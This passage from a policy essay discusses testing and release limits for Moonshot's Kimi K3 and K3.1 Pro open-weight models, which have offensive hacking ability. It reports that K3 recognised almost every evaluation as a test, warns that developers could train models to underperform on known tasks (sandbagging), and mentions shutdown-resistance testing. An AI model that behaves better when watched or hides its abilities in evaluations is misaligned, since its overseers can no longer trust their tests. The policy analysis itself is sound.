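That would not have been expensive. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3 and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens would cost between $300 and $1,500, probably near the lower end because an agent mostly rereads its earlier work, which is billed as input. Forty attempts would cost at least $12,000.

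Reliable success on the practice network would have been a good reason to delay releasing K3's weights, because many real networks are as badly defended. Arbitrary code execution on a substantial share of the ExploitBench tasks would have been another, since no open-weight model was known to manage that. K3 did neither, but its single success justified a short delay for more attempts. The published results alone don't make a strong case for withholding the weights indefinitely.

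Moonshot could have chosen to delay the release, or the Chinese government could have ordered it to, though China's standard for public AI services includes no test of hacking ability. Nobody outside China could have ordered a delay. The US government could have pressed Hugging Face to refuse the files, but Moonshot could have posted them elsewhere.

The October release followed almost the same timetable. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, with its weights due by 4 November. AISI published its much more worrying result over a month after that deadline. If an agreement had required testing first, testers might have wanted to hold back K3.1 Pro rather than K3.

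### Could someone other than the Americans and British do it?

A Chinese tester could have run part of the K3 assessment. ExploitBench is public, and so is Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Concordia AI has tested whether DeepSeek models resist shutdown, and CAICT has experience with many Chinese models. Neither is known to have a practice network like The Last Ones, and CAICT would have to stop anonymizing its results for foreigners to rely on them.

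Singapore is a plausible third country to do the testing. Its AI Verify Foundation makes a testing tool called Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the company. Bucknall and colleagues note that an international network of safety institutes used both this tool and Inspect in a joint trial. A Singaporean tester might be more acceptable to Beijing than CAISI, which belongs to the government that accused Moonshot of theft. The tester would still need specialists in cyberattacks and a lot of computing power.

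A Chinese body could test the model in China while a foreign institute watched and chose some of the test tasks at random. China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools make this arrangement more attractive, because the model would not have to leave the country before its release.

### What a download can and cannot show

After Moonshot publishes a Kimi model, anyone with enough hardware can check what it can do. Testers all run the same files, so they can repeat each other's work. CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking this way in 2025.

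Anzen Research audited K3's behaviour after its release and published all its logs. It pointed out that the British and American institutes had tested K3's abilities but not how it tends to behave. Anzen's results for misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations, and some of its refusal figures reflected the hosting company's filters instead of the model. K3 also identified almost every test as a test. A model that can do this may behave better in tests than elsewhere, so a clean result before release would give only limited reassurance.

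Testers can't tell from the weights how Moonshot trained a model, because different training data could produce models with much the same abilities. They can see that K3.1 Pro is good at hacking but can't confirm that Moonshot removed the data it described. Researchers are developing ways to check whether a particular dataset produced a particular model, but these methods require access to the dataset.

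A download also doesn't show what the company kept. Moonshot may still have the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro that it trained for comparison, and outsiders don't know who can use it or how well the company protects it from theft. An agreement on testing should cover unreleased versions like this one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for securing weights, and that third parties could check compliance without seeing the weights.

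### Withhold weights above an agreed level of danger

Moonshot's current promise is relative to other models. Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's result broadly supports this claim, because K3.1 Pro matched a model from June and newer American models are stronger. But the release also made that level of hacking ability available to anyone with the hardware.

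A fixed limit would deal with this. The parties might agree, for instance, not to publish a model's weights if, after testers have tried to remove its refusals, it completes a certain practice network in more than a fifth of at least 40 attempts. They would have to review the limit as defences improved and keep some tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on the known tasks while remaining dangerous on others.

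Moonshot would give up some business by withholding a model. It could still sell access to the model through its own servers, but it would lose the outside computing capacity that publication brings. A competitor would learn only that the model was too capable to publish.

Competitors would gain customers, though. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot alone had held back, people who wanted a strong open model for hacking could have downloaded DeepSeek's instead. A limit that covered both companies would protect more people, and Moonshot would lose fewer customers.

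Testers would have to examine a model before Moonshot published it, because a later check would come too late for that model. After publication, they could compare hashes to confirm that the published files were the ones they had tested. If a model were just over the limit, Moonshot could first release it to vetted security teams, then publish it more widely once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could exploit.

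### Accept limits on training

A limit on training would restrict what Moonshot may build, whether or not it publishes the result. Publication rules miss some important uses of a model inside the company before release. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. So K3 was helping to speed up Moonshot's own work before the public or any outside tester had seen it.

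The usual proposal is to cap computing power, because chips are easier to track than research ideas. Moonshot would have to disclose which chips it used, where and for how long, including those it rented abroad. A rival could learn a good deal from this about Moonshot's costs, its suppliers and the timing of its next model. Visiting inspectors might also see how the data centres were secured. Washington would also be interested in the records, because they could show whether Moonshot had broken export controls. Beijing is unlikely to allow such checks without a promise about how the information would be used.

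A cap on computing power also weakens as methods improve. Moonshot says K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as K2's. Under a cap set when K2 came out, a developer using K3's methods could now train a model that would have needed about 2.5 times the cap with K2's methods. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly or add tests of what the models can do. They would also have to count the computing used for reinforcement learning, or K3.1 Pro would appear to have used almost the same amount as K3.

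Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware that could verify how people use chips, but call its development "nascent" and say the hardware would have to resist tampering. They suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup. For now, a serious check would need inspectors inside data centres in both countries, and even they might miss an undeclared site.

Moonshot would gain little from being the only company to accept a limit. If every frontier developer accepted one, Moonshot would no longer have to match the spending of much richer American companies. A limit well above its present supply of chips would not restrict it at first.

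### Why would Moonshot agree?

Moonshot has financial reasons to accept some delay before publishing a model's weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a discount substitute, although Just Security describes K3's price as dramatically lower than that of comparable American models. Moonshot was also the only seller of K3 for the eleven days before it released the weights. Afterward, Willison counted seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same $3 as Moonshot.

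A 30-day testing period would therefore give Moonshot a longer monopoly. But it already had more customers than its computers could serve. Trusted hosts could ease the shortage by running the model under contract during that period, with filters and monitoring. Moonshot already works with such companies before it publishes, since its launch post for K3 mentions preparing the release with "inference partners".

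Foreign markets also give Moonshot a reason to accept testing. It wants licence fees from large cloud companies, which need a reason to believe that hosting Kimi won't embarrass them. A good report from a respected tester would help. It would help much more if passing the test also protected Moonshot from a ban, as under Just Security's proposal to admit any model that passes to the American market. That offer would be worth far less if Washington could still blacklist the company over distillation afterwards.

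Beijing could push Moonshot toward openness or toward caution. The Wire China reports that Xi's July speech encouraged open source but also warned about AI's advance. Moonshot can follow the first message by publishing everything, or the second by holding back its most dangerous models. If Beijing endorsed an agreement, the company would not have to guess which message mattered more. Without such an agreement, sharing an unreleased model with a British institute could look disloyal.

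### Must American developers accept the same duties?

The first steps don't require an international agreement. Moonshot published its hacking scores without one, and it could commission an outside test now. The United States could also make testing a condition of sale for all models. Just Security describes two proposals for this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and a bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors.

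To be accepted, limits on publication or training would almost certainly have to apply equally to American companies. Chinese officials and commentators already suspect that American safety proposals protect American companies, and a rule that applied only to Kimi would confirm that suspicion.

The same rule can still burden companies very differently. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would hardly affect Anthropic, which keeps its strongest models private, but it would disrupt Moonshot's business model. A cap on training would at first restrict American companies more, because they have far more chips. Anyone can also run checks on a downloaded model that they can't run on a closed one. A fair agreement would therefore require more of American companies in other ways, such as letting inspectors see what their unreleased models do inside the company, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

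If duties were equal, the two countries would also have to agree on who tests whose models. Beijing is unlikely to let CAISI decide what happens to Kimi while no Chinese institute may examine Claude, and Anthropic would not send Claude's weights to Beijing. Each country could test its own companies' models using a common protocol, while observers from a third country choose some of the tasks and watch the runs. Before trying this on an unreleased model, both sides could practise on K3.1 Pro, whose weights they already have.
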